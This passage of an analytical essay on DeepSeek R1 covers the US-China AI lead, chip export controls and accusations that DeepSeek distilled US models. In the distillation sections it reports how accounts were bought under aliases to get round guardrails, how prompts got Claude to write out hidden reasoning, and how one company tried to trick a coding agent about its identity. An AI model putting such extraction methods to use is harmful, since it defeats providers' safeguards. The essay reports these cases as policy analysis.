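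On 13 March, OpenAI submitted its view to the White House, which was collecting proposals for an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that America still had a lead but that DeepSeek showed it "is not wide and is narrowing". He judged R1's reasoning "at best on par with several US models" and valued the model mainly as a gauge of where the competition stood. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. This is a trend in prices, so it can't directly confirm Amodei's fourfold fall in training costs. It does make R1's low price look less exceptional, although R1 undercut o1 by a factor of 27 within months.

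The laboratories agreed that the United States was ahead but disagreed about how its lead would change. Altman and Lehane expected the lead to shrink or thought it was already shrinking. Amodei thought DeepSeek had benefited from a temporary opportunity, and that the leaders would pull away again as RL became more expensive. Hassabis gave no view on the size of the lead in either report.

Kai-Fu Lee, who heads the Chinese start-up 01.AI and used to run Google in China, gave the lowest figure. In a late March interview, he said China had previously been six to nine months behind "in everything". According to The Standard's *DeepSeek narrows China US AI gap to three months*, he now put it about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in specific areas. One of these was infrastructure software engineering, the kind of work that had let DeepSeek train V3 efficiently on H800s.

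| Source | Date in 2025 | Estimate of the US lead | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January | About 6 months | V3 against US models, on software efficiency |
| Marcus | 27 January | Close to a tie | Several Chinese releases within weeks |
| Sacks | 28 January | 3 to 6 months | R1 against o1 |
| Amodei | 29 January | 7 to 10 months | V3 against older US models, by training date |
| Altman | 31 January | Smaller than in previous years | None given |
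| Lehane | 13 March | "Not wide", and narrowing | R1 level with several US models |
| Lee | Late March | About 3 months in some areas, none in others | Judgement of separate technologies |

Almost everyone in the table had something to gain. Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek and wanted tighter chip controls, and his case for them required DeepSeek to be a serious rival but not proof that the controls had failed. OpenAI used the same letter to ask for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material, and a narrowing lead made both requests sound more urgent. Concern about China's progress was common, and Just Security found it in nearly every submission it reviewed. Sacks was defending Trump's plans for data centres, and Lee was speaking for an industry he belonged to. These interests did not all favour the same estimate, yet everyone who gave a figure for the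 whole field put the lead between three and ten months. It was very probably in that range, at least for models the public could see. Unreleased models, of which o3 was a known example, could have made it longer.

### Predictions that later events could test

In early 2025, nobody could tell by studying R1 more closely whether the US lead was shrinking or the two countries were only temporarily level. But both sides made forecasts, some with dates.

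| Source | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The period in which several companies could build good reasoning models would soon end | Many companies staying close to the best reasoning models as RL budgets grew |
| Amodei | US companies would soon match V3's low training cost | US training costs for V3's level of capability staying well above DeepSeek's |
| Amodei | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026–2027 | No such system by the end of 2027 |
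| Patel and colleagues | Followers would take longer to match new capabilities | A lag that stayed the same or shrank |
| Patel and colleagues | A further fivefold fall in cost by the end of 2025 would be no surprise | Costs for the same capability falling much more slowly |
| Altman | OpenAI would build better models but keep a smaller lead than before | OpenAI falling behind, or regaining its earlier margin |
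| Marcus | Rivals would quickly match GPT-5 or its equivalent, whoever built it | One country holding a clear lead for a year or more |
| Marcus | Neither country would reach artificial general intelligence by the end of 2027 | Either country reaching it |

Some of these estimates are compatible. Rivals might match every new model within a few months, as Marcus expected, even if the lag slowly grew. The sharpest conflict is over the trend in the lag. Amodei expected it to grow, as did Patel and colleagues, but OpenAI told the White House it was shrinking. Both claims would be wrong if the lag stayed at about six months.

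The same six-month lag would mean a larger difference in ability if AI improved faster. Amodei thought this difference could become decisive, because AI systems would eventually help build better ones, and a temporary lead might then become a lasting one. He argued that whether China could get millions of chips would determine whether it had such systems too. Marcus expected only incremental advances from language models, in which case a six-month lag would hardly matter.

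## Whether R1 showed that export controls were failing

Many people concluded from R1 that the chip controls were failing, but they meant at least four different things. Some thought DeepSeek had obtained enough chips despite the controls. Others thought a shortage of chips had forced its engineers to innovate, or that better algorithms had made chips less important. Nvidia and some commentators argued that the controls cost US companies sales and pushed China to build its own chips. Some of these claims conflict, since a shortage cannot have made DeepSeek inventive if it had all the chips it needed.

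### How DeepSeek could buy H800s

Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators on 29 January 2025 that DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia's chips and found ways around the controls (Bloomberg Law, *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’*, 2025). Five days later, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wrote to Lutnick that "DeepSeek is an export control failure" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They blamed both smuggling and the gap in the 2022 rule that let Nvidia sell the H800 legally.

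CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains how that gap arose. The officials behind the 2022 rule expected it to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design anything better for them. They did not know that Nvidia's chips contain tiny fuses, which the company normally blows to switch off defective parts. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links and sold them as A800s. The H800 needed only a minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. In the 12 months through that October, Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China, though this includes chips for other uses. Warren and Hawley attributed the delay to lobbying by Nvidia and other chipmakers.

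Lutnick's suggestion that DeepSeek evaded the rules has less support, at least for V3. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence of evasion and calculated that DeepSeek's methods could reach the reported efficiency on H800s. But it is hard to tell from a finished model which chips trained it. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought the design was evidence that DeepSeek had used H800s, because its elaborate management of traffic between chips made sense only on them. That slightly overstates the case, since links between machines were a bottleneck too, but it is hard to see why a company with plenty of H100s would have gone to so much trouble.

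In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), wrote in a letter that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek get near-frontier results from its H800s. The letter cites Nvidia records that attribute V3's efficiency to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". DeepSeek's public paper on V3 uses the same phrase, so the quotation is weak evidence of what Nvidia's engineers contributed. Moolenaar acknowledged that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time.

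DeepSeek therefore seems to have trained V3 on chips that it could buy legally before October 2023. This is the basis for the argument that R1 was a test of the 2022 rule, not the stricter one in force when it came out. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, and Sihao Huang made this timing argument in January 2025. They wrote that real restrictions began only in October 2023 and that hardware controls work slowly because buyers keep the chips they already have. They expected the real test to come when Chinese companies had to replace or expand their data centres, especially if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips.

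In a commentary that Heim co-wrote, RAND argued that an earlier ban would have left DeepSeek with the H20. The H100 has 6.7 times the H20's computing power, so training V3 would have taken about 18.7 million GPU-hours instead of 2.8 million, if the H20s had run equally efficiently. On 2,048 chips, the run would have taken more than a year instead of two months. To finish in two months, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s.

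That would have been a serious burden, but it might not have stopped DeepSeek, since Patel and colleagues believed that most of the 50,000 Hopper chips held by DeepSeek and High-Flyer were H20s. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper that called hardware controls futile two months before R1, reported that Chinese laboratories were already training leading models on H20s. The timing argument explains why R1 does not count against the 2023 rule, but it doesn't show that the rule would have stopped DeepSeek.

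### Tens of thousands of chips or a million

Amodei's main reply to the claim that DeepSeek got enough chips despite the controls was that it had got relatively few. He did not think the controls were meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He wrote that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to move.

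Amodei valued DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, which puts a million at $20 billion. CSIS cites interviews with eight smuggling networks that had each completed more than $100 million in business. At Amodei's price, $100 million buys 5,000 chips. The difference in scale he had in mind is real, since eight networks of that size would supply 40,000 chips, not far below DeepSeek's estimated total, but a million chips would take 200 networks.

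Other facts in CSIS's account are harder for him to explain. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, all legally. Together they had as much computing power as about 150,000 H100s, and for running finished models they were equivalent to considerably more. Government officials also told CSIS that Huawei had used shell companies to order more than 2 million AI chip dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two, and about a quarter of the units fail in assembly, so the stockpile could yield some 750,000 working chips.

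China had therefore acquired chips or their main components on the scale that Amodei considered hard to hide, although they were weaker than the H100. He wanted to ban the H20, and the Commerce Department tightened the rules for TSMC's customers in January 2025. Both gaps in the controls thus support his recommendations, but not his statement that the controls were "actually working". He based that statement partly on DeepSeek's reported mixture of chips, reasoning that without controls it would have had only H100s. But CSIS notes that while the A800 and H800 were on sale, they were so close to the A100 and H100 that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling.

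### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Brookings made the clearest case that a shortage of chips helps China, writing that "scarcity fosters innovation." It argued that companies with vast computing power feel less pressure to use it well, whereas DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not simply add more of the best chips. Brookings considered it inevitable that China would eventually make its own leading chips, and would then have both the computing power and the efficient algorithms. Thompson also thought that earlier versions of the chip ban had led directly to DeepSeek's innovations. He argued that US laboratories had spent little time on optimisation because it was easier to pay Nvidia for better hardware. Heim's RAND colleagues Carter Price and Brien Alkire did not share his view either, and thought US policy had pushed firms such as DeepSeek to optimise.

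Scarcity explains well why DeepSeek worked on the traffic between chips for V3, but most of that work made up for slow links and would help a company with faster ones less. More of V3's low cost comes from its mixture of experts and its compressed memory, which help on any chip.

In a July 2024 interview, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated under the title *DeepSeek*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said the compressed memory began with a young researcher who had reviewed how attention mechanisms were developing and thought of designing an alternative. Liang also said that DeepSeek studied new architectures to get stronger models from limited resources. So a shortage may have encouraged the research, but he did not present the work as a response to export controls.

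CSIS objects that every leading AI company was already pursuing efficiency because it saves so much money. High-Flyer did so before the controls existed, since profits in high-speed trading can depend on billionths of a second. CSIS also asks how much further China would have got with unrestricted chips. It points out that Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made, so each chip kept out of China went to a customer elsewhere, usually in the United States.

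Heim and Huang add that a company may need many chips to develop methods that use few, because those methods come out of long series of failed experiments. RAND argues that if scarcity were such an advantage, start-ups with little computing power would lead the field, rather than a company that had spent over $500 million on chips. That comparison is too simple, because a company can have enough chips to run experiments and still be short enough of them that it has to use them efficiently, which was roughly DeepSeek's position.

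CSIS's question about what China would have done without the controls is the more serious problem for Brookings. A developer that gets only a quarter of the chips it wants, and becomes twice as efficient as a result, still has only half the effective computing power it would have had. For the controls to speed up China's progress, the added efficiency has to more than make up for the missing chips, and neither Brookings nor Thompson tried to show that it did.

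### Liang's remarks on chips

Liang himself said in the same interview that chip bans, not money, were DeepSeek's problem. He was speaking to a Chinese business publication six months before R1, so he was probably not trying to influence Washington. His remark is good evidence that he would have bought more or better chips if he could, but it doesn't show how many months the lack of them delayed DeepSeek.

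CSIS also reports Liang as saying that US restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power, and explains this as the penalty for using the H800. The translated interview does not support that reading. Liang estimated that China's best developers were behind the best foreign ones by a factor of 2 in model structure and training methods, and by another factor of 2 in how much they learned from their data. They therefore needed

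2 × 2 = 4

times the computation for the same result. He was describing weaker methods, which better chips would not have fixed. Heim and Huang quote the same estimate as evidence of a fourfold disadvantage in computing power, which also blurs the difference between having fewer chips and making poorer use of them. The estimate is awkward for Brookings too. Almost two years after the controls began, Liang still thought that Chinese methods were less efficient than foreign ones.

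His complaint about chips is in tension with part of Amodei's case. On 6 January, Amodei and Pottinger cited a similar complaint from a Chinese executive as proof that the controls worked. On 29 January, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than US companies and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. The two statements are compatible if the controls limited what DeepSeek could do next more than what it had already done. Amodei expected the difference in computing power to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres.

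Liang apparently still held this view in 2026. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports on leaked minutes, which DeepSeek had not confirmed, in which he attributes all the differences between the two countries in talent, models and applications to computing power. According to the minutes, he also said that China invests less capital in AI, so by then he no longer considered chip bans the only constraint.

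### What better algorithms do to the value of chips

*Whack-a-Chip* argued that hardware limits fail because better software can get the same results from weaker chips, and R1 seemed to confirm this. Training costs keep falling, so chip limits that prevent a company from building today's best model will not prevent it from building an equally good one later.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had described the other half of this process more than a year before R1. In their model, the performance p that a developer can reach depends on its investment i in computing power:

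p = f(i)

Better algorithms and cheaper hardware raise f(i), the performance that a given investment i buys. More developers can then afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer also gets better performance for the same spending, which they call the performance effect. By the time followers reach the leader's earlier performance, the leader has improved further.

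Amodei and CSIS applied this reasoning to DeepSeek. The company had published its methods, so US companies could use them on far more chips. Heim and Huang expressed relief that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s rather than 200,000 of Nvidia's newest B200s.

Amodei's hypothetical scaling curve illustrates when this reply holds. On that curve, each tenfold increase in either spending or efficiency adds 20 percentage points to the share of coding tasks a model solves.

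| Improvement in efficiency | Developer spending $10 million | Developer spending $100 million | Lead of the larger developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Tenfold, for the smaller developer only | 60% | 60% | None |
| Tenfold, for both | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Threefold for the smaller, tenfold for the larger | About 50% | 80% | About 30 points |
| Thousandfold, for both | 100% | 100% | None |

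If both developers get the same improvement, the larger one keeps its lead but gains no more points than the smaller one. Amodei's claim that efficiency gains favour whoever has more chips therefore needs a further assumption. The improvement might be larger for bigger training runs, or points might be worth more at higher scores. He suggested that another tenfold increase in spending might make the difference between an undergraduate's ability and a PhD's, and an AI that can do original research might be worth far more than one that passes exams.

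Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found some evidence that the efficiency gains from better algorithms grow with scale. They trained small language models with older and newer methods and compared how much computation each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM, an older design, needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated their results to the much larger models of 2023, 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured logarithmically, came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both gains depend on scale. They concluded that algorithmic progress had brought larger benefits to developers with more computing power.

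The study's largest models had only 29 million parameters, however, so the extrapolation is long. It also treated mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold saving. The study supports Amodei's claim about AI in general but does not show that V3's particular methods were worth more to a larger company.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because their runs kept growing. If their computing power were limited for a long time, they might instead find methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories do to some extent. This more careful version of the scarcity argument implies that the controls could become less effective the longer they last.

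The leader's advantage also disappears once a task leaves no room for improvement, as in the last row of the table. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. If a military task needs only the ability of a 2025 model, a US lead in 2027 will not stop China from using AI for that task.

A shortage of chips would still limit how widely China could use such a model. Heim and Huang estimated that AI companies use 60% to 80% of their computing power for deployment, which includes running models for users. They expected a shortage to hinder large-scale uses such as mass surveillance much more than an application with a single user. DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users temporarily after R1 made it famous. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of computing capacity was a far more likely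 cause.

### Lost sales and Chinese chips

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made the commercial case against the controls in May 2025. "The export control was a failure," he told reporters in Taipei, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). He said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% since Biden took office, and that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to move faster.

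Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* that Nvidia had written down $5.5 billion of inventory after the government began requiring licences for its China chips that spring. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts* that by June the company was leaving China out of its forecasts. CSIS's point that Nvidia could sell every chip elsewhere is true of the H100 but applies less well to chips it had already built for China.

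R1 has little bearing on Huang's argument, because DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips. Industry sources told CSIS that DeepSeek had evaluated Huawei's chips and software and thought they were years from being a workable alternative. R1 is indirectly relevant because DeepSeek's engineers had worked below CUDA, the software that ties most developers to Nvidia's chips, to control the H800 in detail. CSIS feared that engineers with this ability could help Huawei build a competitor to CUDA.

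China already wanted its own chips before the October 2022 export controls. According to CSIS, the Communist Party had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was preparing to have TSMC manufacture an AI chip in 2020. US restrictions on Huawei stopped that plan, and Nvidia got the business. The controls gave Chinese customers another reason to buy local chips but made those chips harder to produce. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips in China, could fit about 80 of the relevant dies on a wafer, but only about 16 were fully functional.

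*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. But it argues that controls are unlikely to preserve a performance gap for long, since they have rarely stopped technology from spreading. Amodei largely shared this view, so his disagreement with Huang is partly about which decade matters. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he considered that almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period for AI to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

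### Amodei's two worlds

Amodei wanted the US to stay ahead during that critical period. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He took it for granted that several US companies would have these resources, but was unsure whether China would.

If China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have AI that brought extremely rapid advances in science and technology. Amodei called this a bipolar world and doubted that it would stay balanced. China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses, and with its large industrial base it might take a commanding lead. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least temporarily. In this unipolar world, they might use their AI to make their lead last. Amodei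 believed that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

In the ChinaTalk interview he gave a second reason for wanting a lead. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could use six months of that time to make its systems safe, but if the two countries were level, neither could slow down without falling behind. He admitted that the plan might not work.

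Amodei's own figures give a rough estimate of how long the unipolar world might last. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, a system that needs a million chips at first needs 250,000 a year later and 62,500 after two years. A company with 50,000 chips of the same kind could build it after about 26 months. The delay would probably be longer, because some of the fall in cost comes from better hardware, which the controls would deny to China, and US companies may keep their best methods secret. Even so, his argument depends on AI turning a lead of a few years into a permanent one, and R1 provided no evidence either way on whether that could happen.

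Amodei and Huang both argued for policies that suited their companies. Thompson called Anthropic "probably the biggest loser of the weekend" because it depends on selling access to its models, which cheaper rivals can easily undercut. Export controls hold back one of those rivals by making computing power scarcer in China. Nvidia earned $17 billion from Chinese customers in the financial year that ended in January 2025. But neither man took his position because of R1. Amodei had published his case two weeks before its release, and by Warren and Hawley's account Nvidia had been lobbying against tighter rules since at least 2023.

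### What would have counted against each side

Warren and Hawley called R1 a failure of the controls, while Amodei wrote that it "does not mean the export controls failed". All three still concluded that the government should ban the H20 and close the remaining gaps. If DeepSeek had released a poor model, supporters could have said that the controls were working and should be strengthened. If a good model and a poor one can both be used to justify tighter controls, R1 is not evidence for them. Critics could also have kept their position after a poor model, by taking it as proof that China was no threat and that the lost sales had been pointless.

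R1 is little evidence either way on whether the October 2023 rule worked, because DeepSeek already had its H800s when the rule took effect. R1 does count against the 2022 rule, which was supposed to leave Chinese developers with much weaker chips. It also gave many people a higher opinion of Chinese engineers. That could make denying them chips more valuable, as Amodei thought, but it does not make the controls easier to enforce.

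Later events could test the arguments better:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Controls can keep China far short of US computing power (Amodei) | Chinese companies assembling around a million advanced chips despite the rules |
| China will get enough chips anyway (*Whack-a-Chip*) | Chinese developers delaying or shrinking their largest training runs for lack of chips |
| Scarcity speeds China up (Brookings) | US developers with plentiful chips becoming more efficient just as fast |
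| Better algorithms make chips matter less (*Whack-a-Chip*) | US companies pulling further ahead after adopting DeepSeek's methods |
| Controls build up China's chip industry (Huang) | Huawei's output remaining a few per cent of Nvidia's |

The size of the US lead is a less reliable test than any of these, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with unrestricted access to chips. If Chinese models stayed six months behind, supporters could say the controls had prevented China from catching up, and critics could say the controls had made no difference.

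## The charge that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of US models

OpenAI and several US officials say that DeepSeek distilled US models to build R1, meaning that it trained its own model on their answers. If they are right, R1 owed part of its ability to the computing power US companies had used to train their models, and controls on chips could not have stopped DeepSeek from benefiting from it.

### OpenAI's accusation and the House committee's report

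On 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release, OpenAI said that DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" based its work on the output of OpenAI's models (Axios, *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, 2025). OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation, which would breach its terms of service (Semafor, *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model*, 2025), but it declined to give details (AIN, 2025). Sacks was more definite, telling Fox News that OpenAI had the evidence, according to Nolan's *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025). Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation.

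Distillation is common and not illegal in itself. OpenAI's complaint was that its terms forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs.

The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China jointly released a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on 16 April 2025 (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). The committee found it "highly likely that DeepSeek used unlawful model distillation techniques", a conclusion that Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute later quoted in testimony to the committee.

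According to CyberScoop, US industry leaders told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts for leading US models. It also quotes an unnamed OpenAI executive, who wrote that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees getting round the models' guardrails "to extract reasoning outputs". This was much more specific than the January statement. But outsiders got only a summary of OpenAI's review, without the queries or account records. The committee was also relying on companies that compete with DeepSeek, so its finding does not independently confirm what OpenAI had said.

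### DeepSeek's answer in *Nature*

DeepSeek answered the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed R1 paper. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reports. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, they said they had pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data. They acknowledged, however, that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". V3-Base may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly and unintentionally.

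This denial is narrower than the accusation because it covers only pretraining and reasoning examples. DeepSeek also fine-tuned on examples of writing, translation and factual answers, which it could have taken from a US model without contradicting either statement. Outsiders cannot check because DeepSeek did not publish its training data. Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* presents a commentary that criticizes the *Nature* paper for this lack of transparency and for being hard to reproduce. OpenAI and DeepSeek have each described their own records but kept them private.

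### What DeepSeek could have copied

How much the charge matters depends on the stage of training.

| Stage | Source of the data, by DeepSeek's account | Opportunity for US outputs to enter |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base pretraining | Web pages and e-books | Certain, through AI-written web pages |
| V3 chat fine-tuning | An internal R1 model for reasoning; other sources for general tasks | Considerable, especially in general tasks |
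| R1-Zero's RL | The model's own answers, which a program scored by rule | None beyond what V3-Base already knew |
| R1's cold-start data | R1-Zero's solutions, which people and V3 rewrote | Possible, but only a few thousand examples |
| R1's main fine-tuning | About 600,000 reasoning examples from an earlier stage of R1, and 200,000 others | Mostly in the 200,000, some of which came from V3's fine-tuning data |

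The web pages could have helped with RL, even though any US model outputs in them were collected by accident. RL needs a base model that already gets some answers right, and Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that V3-Base may have done so because of its web data, which could have included answers from US models. But any developer that trains on recent web pages gets some of this help, including US developers, so it gave DeepSeek no special advantage.

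Copying o1's reasoning would have been more serious but also harder, because OpenAI showed customers only a summary of it. DeepSeek could still have trained on o1's answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

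However, the timing makes it unlikely that most of R1's ability came from o1. Until 5 December 2024, customers could use only a smaller version of o1 and the preview, which was much weaker than R1. By late December, DeepSeek had already used an internal R1 model to generate reasoning examples for V3, which left at most three weeks for the finished o1 to contribute to the internal model. A model trained on another model's outputs can surpass it if the developer keeps only the correct answers and then adds RL, but much of the result then comes from RL.

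Other groups soon showed that the RL works without DeepSeek's data. In January 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, applied rule-scored RL to a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and it learned to check and revise its attempts at a number puzzle. A team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used about 8,000 mathematics problems to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose AIME score rose from 17% to 33%. These models were far weaker than R1, but neither team gave its model worked solutions from OpenAI to imitate. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the *Nature* paper's referees, told Scientific American that he could not be certain R1 had learned nothing from OpenAI's examples, but that the replications suggested DeepSeek's method did not need them.

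Qwen models are an imperfect test because they may themselves have been trained on the outputs of US models. The Reuters investigation cites an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. The Hong Kong team partly answered this objection by getting similar gains with base models from Meta and Mistral. But their results concern only the RL stage and cannot show where DeepSeek got the rest of its data.

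R1 certainly learned something from US models indirectly, and it is plausible that DeepSeek also deliberately copied their outputs for general fine-tuning. The claim that DeepSeek got R1's reasoning mainly from o1 is poorly supported.

### The accusations of early 2026

A year after R1, the companies made broader accusations. In a memo on 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US laboratories. Seetharaman and Arámburo quote its claim that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised their access by going through other companies' routers, which pass queries to many different models. According to Taipei Times, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and that networks of unauthorised resellers were helping users evade its controls. Lawfare notes that in the same month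 Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model.

Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it counted more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese companies had made with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused a fourth company, Alibaba, in a letter to two senators, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

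| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Multiple of DeepSeek's total |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 23 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 87 |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | 192 |

Anthropic dated Alibaba's campaign to the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June, so the campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, Alibaba would have matched DeepSeek's total in less than six hours. DeepSeek, which had made distillation a political issue, was by far the smallest user of Claude on the list.

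A small number of exchanges can still be valuable. DeepSeek's 150,000 would equal almost a fifth of R1's main fine-tuning set, and a few thousand examples had been enough for the cold-start stage. Anthropic also described DeepSeek's prompts to Claude. Some gave it a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning step by step, which is a way to get a chain of thought from a model that hides its own. Others had Claude grade answers against written criteria to supply rewards for RL. Such help is needed for tasks without checkable answers, though not for rule-scored RL like R1-Zero's. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

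Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations, and that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Like OpenAI, Anthropic kept the underlying records private and had a commercial interest in the outcome. But several companies reported the same kind of behaviour on separate systems, and Just Security says OpenAI's disclosure corroborates Anthropic's. These reports make it hard to dismiss the whole pattern as invention. The evidence about R1 is much weaker, because Anthropic did not say when DeepSeek's campaign took place or connect it to that model.

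### The September 2026 advisory and China's reply

The US government made its own accusation on 8 September 2026, when its signals intelligence, cybersecurity and law enforcement agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

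In the advisory, the agencies also make specific allegations about later models. They allege, for example, that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also accuse MiniMax of trying to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The passage on DeepSeek lists 12 US models that the company supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after R1's release in January 2025. These include Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July) and GPT-5 (August). Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared in late September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant the new versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but the list does not explain how the company built the R1 that alarmed investors. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps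 one or two small OpenAI models were available in time, and the list does not include o1.

The skills the agencies say DeepSeek copied are mostly legal work, writing, answering questions, coaching and agentic functions. These are closer to what general fine-tuning teaches than to the competition mathematics in which R1 stood out. V3 had also scored far above GPT-4o on the AIME, so it is very unlikely to have gained that ability by imitating GPT-4o's answers.

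The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but that data would not have cost much to buy. Epoch AI thought that R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples contained a few billion tokens. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, 4 billion would have cost $240,000. Distillation mainly saves a follower the cost of developing the teacher model.

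China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory's claims as unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, said the agencies had provided no evidence. The agencies did name models and methods, but a reader cannot verify the attribution from the advisory.

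In July, China's commerce ministry said that many US companies distil Chinese models too (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Even if that is true, the two practices are not always equivalent, because R1's licence permits distillation, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it.

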